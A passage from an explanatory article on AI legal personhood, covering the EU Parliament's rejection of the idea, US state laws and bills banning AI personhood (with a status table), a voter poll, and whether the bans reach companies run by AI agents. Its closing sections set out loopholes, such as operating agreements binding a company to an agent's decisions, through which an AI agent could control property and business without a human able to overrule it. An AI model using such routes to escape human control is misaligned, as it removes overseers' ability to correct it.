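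The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Agents now negotiate contracts and run shops, which weakens the experts' point about abilities, but their point about the humans behind a company is no weaker. Lawyers raise much the same objection to companies with no members.

Legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, according to Alexander and Caviola. Idaho's came first, before the release of ChatGPT, and its supporters were mostly thinking of rights for animals and nature. Later bills are mainly about AI. The sponsor of Ohio's bill, Thaddeus Claggett, argues that only humans are made in God's image. The table gives the position in September 2026.

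| State | Status | What the text covers |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment from the legal definition of a person |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Stops government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI, animals, plants, bodies of water and other things |
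| Tennessee | Law | Denies legal personhood to AI |
| Ohio, Missouri | Bills | Declare AI non-sentient and bar it from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm |
| Wisconsin | Bill, not enacted | Would have declared AI not conscious and barred it from marrying or having any other legal rights or responsibilities |

Ohio's bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of December 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends. The bans seem to fit public opinion. In a June 2026 poll cited by Brakel, 77 percent of registered voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 percent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

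The four laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights in those states before. They mainly stop judges from recognising an AI system as a person. The retailer could still sue Seller A or Seller B there, and a ban on personhood doesn't prevent a court from seizing Seller C's wallet as property.

Alexander and Caviola consider the bans premature and prefer narrower ones, such as bans on voting or access to bank accounts. They worry that broad bans will be hard to undo if legal status later proves useful for controlling agents. That difficulty seems small today, since a legislature could amend its ban in the same bill that created the status. Their objection to the declarations about consciousness is stronger, because a legislature can decide who may own property but not whether a system has experiences.

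### Whether the bans reach AI-run companies

According to Alexander and Caviola, the enacted laws do not address whether something that is not a person can run a company. Seller B could therefore trade in Idaho or Utah without the AI that runs it becoming a legal person. A state that bans AI personhood to keep AI systems from controlling property would leave open the easiest way for them to do so, which is to run a company.

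Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI from corporate office. It could affect Aineko LLC, the Ohio company that the agent Manfred supposedly formed. If Manfred were formally its manager, a human would have to take over. But the owner could name a human manager who approved whatever Manfred proposed. The owner could also follow Bayern's method and write an operating agreement that required the company to carry out the software's decisions without giving the software a title.

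The ban might not apply to companies from other states either, which was LoPucki's worry. A Delaware AIC could probably keep its AI manager while selling chairs to a shop in Ohio. To prevent that, Ohio would have to regulate sales within the state, for example by requiring any company that trades there through an AI agent to name a person who can overrule the agent and is liable for its debts.
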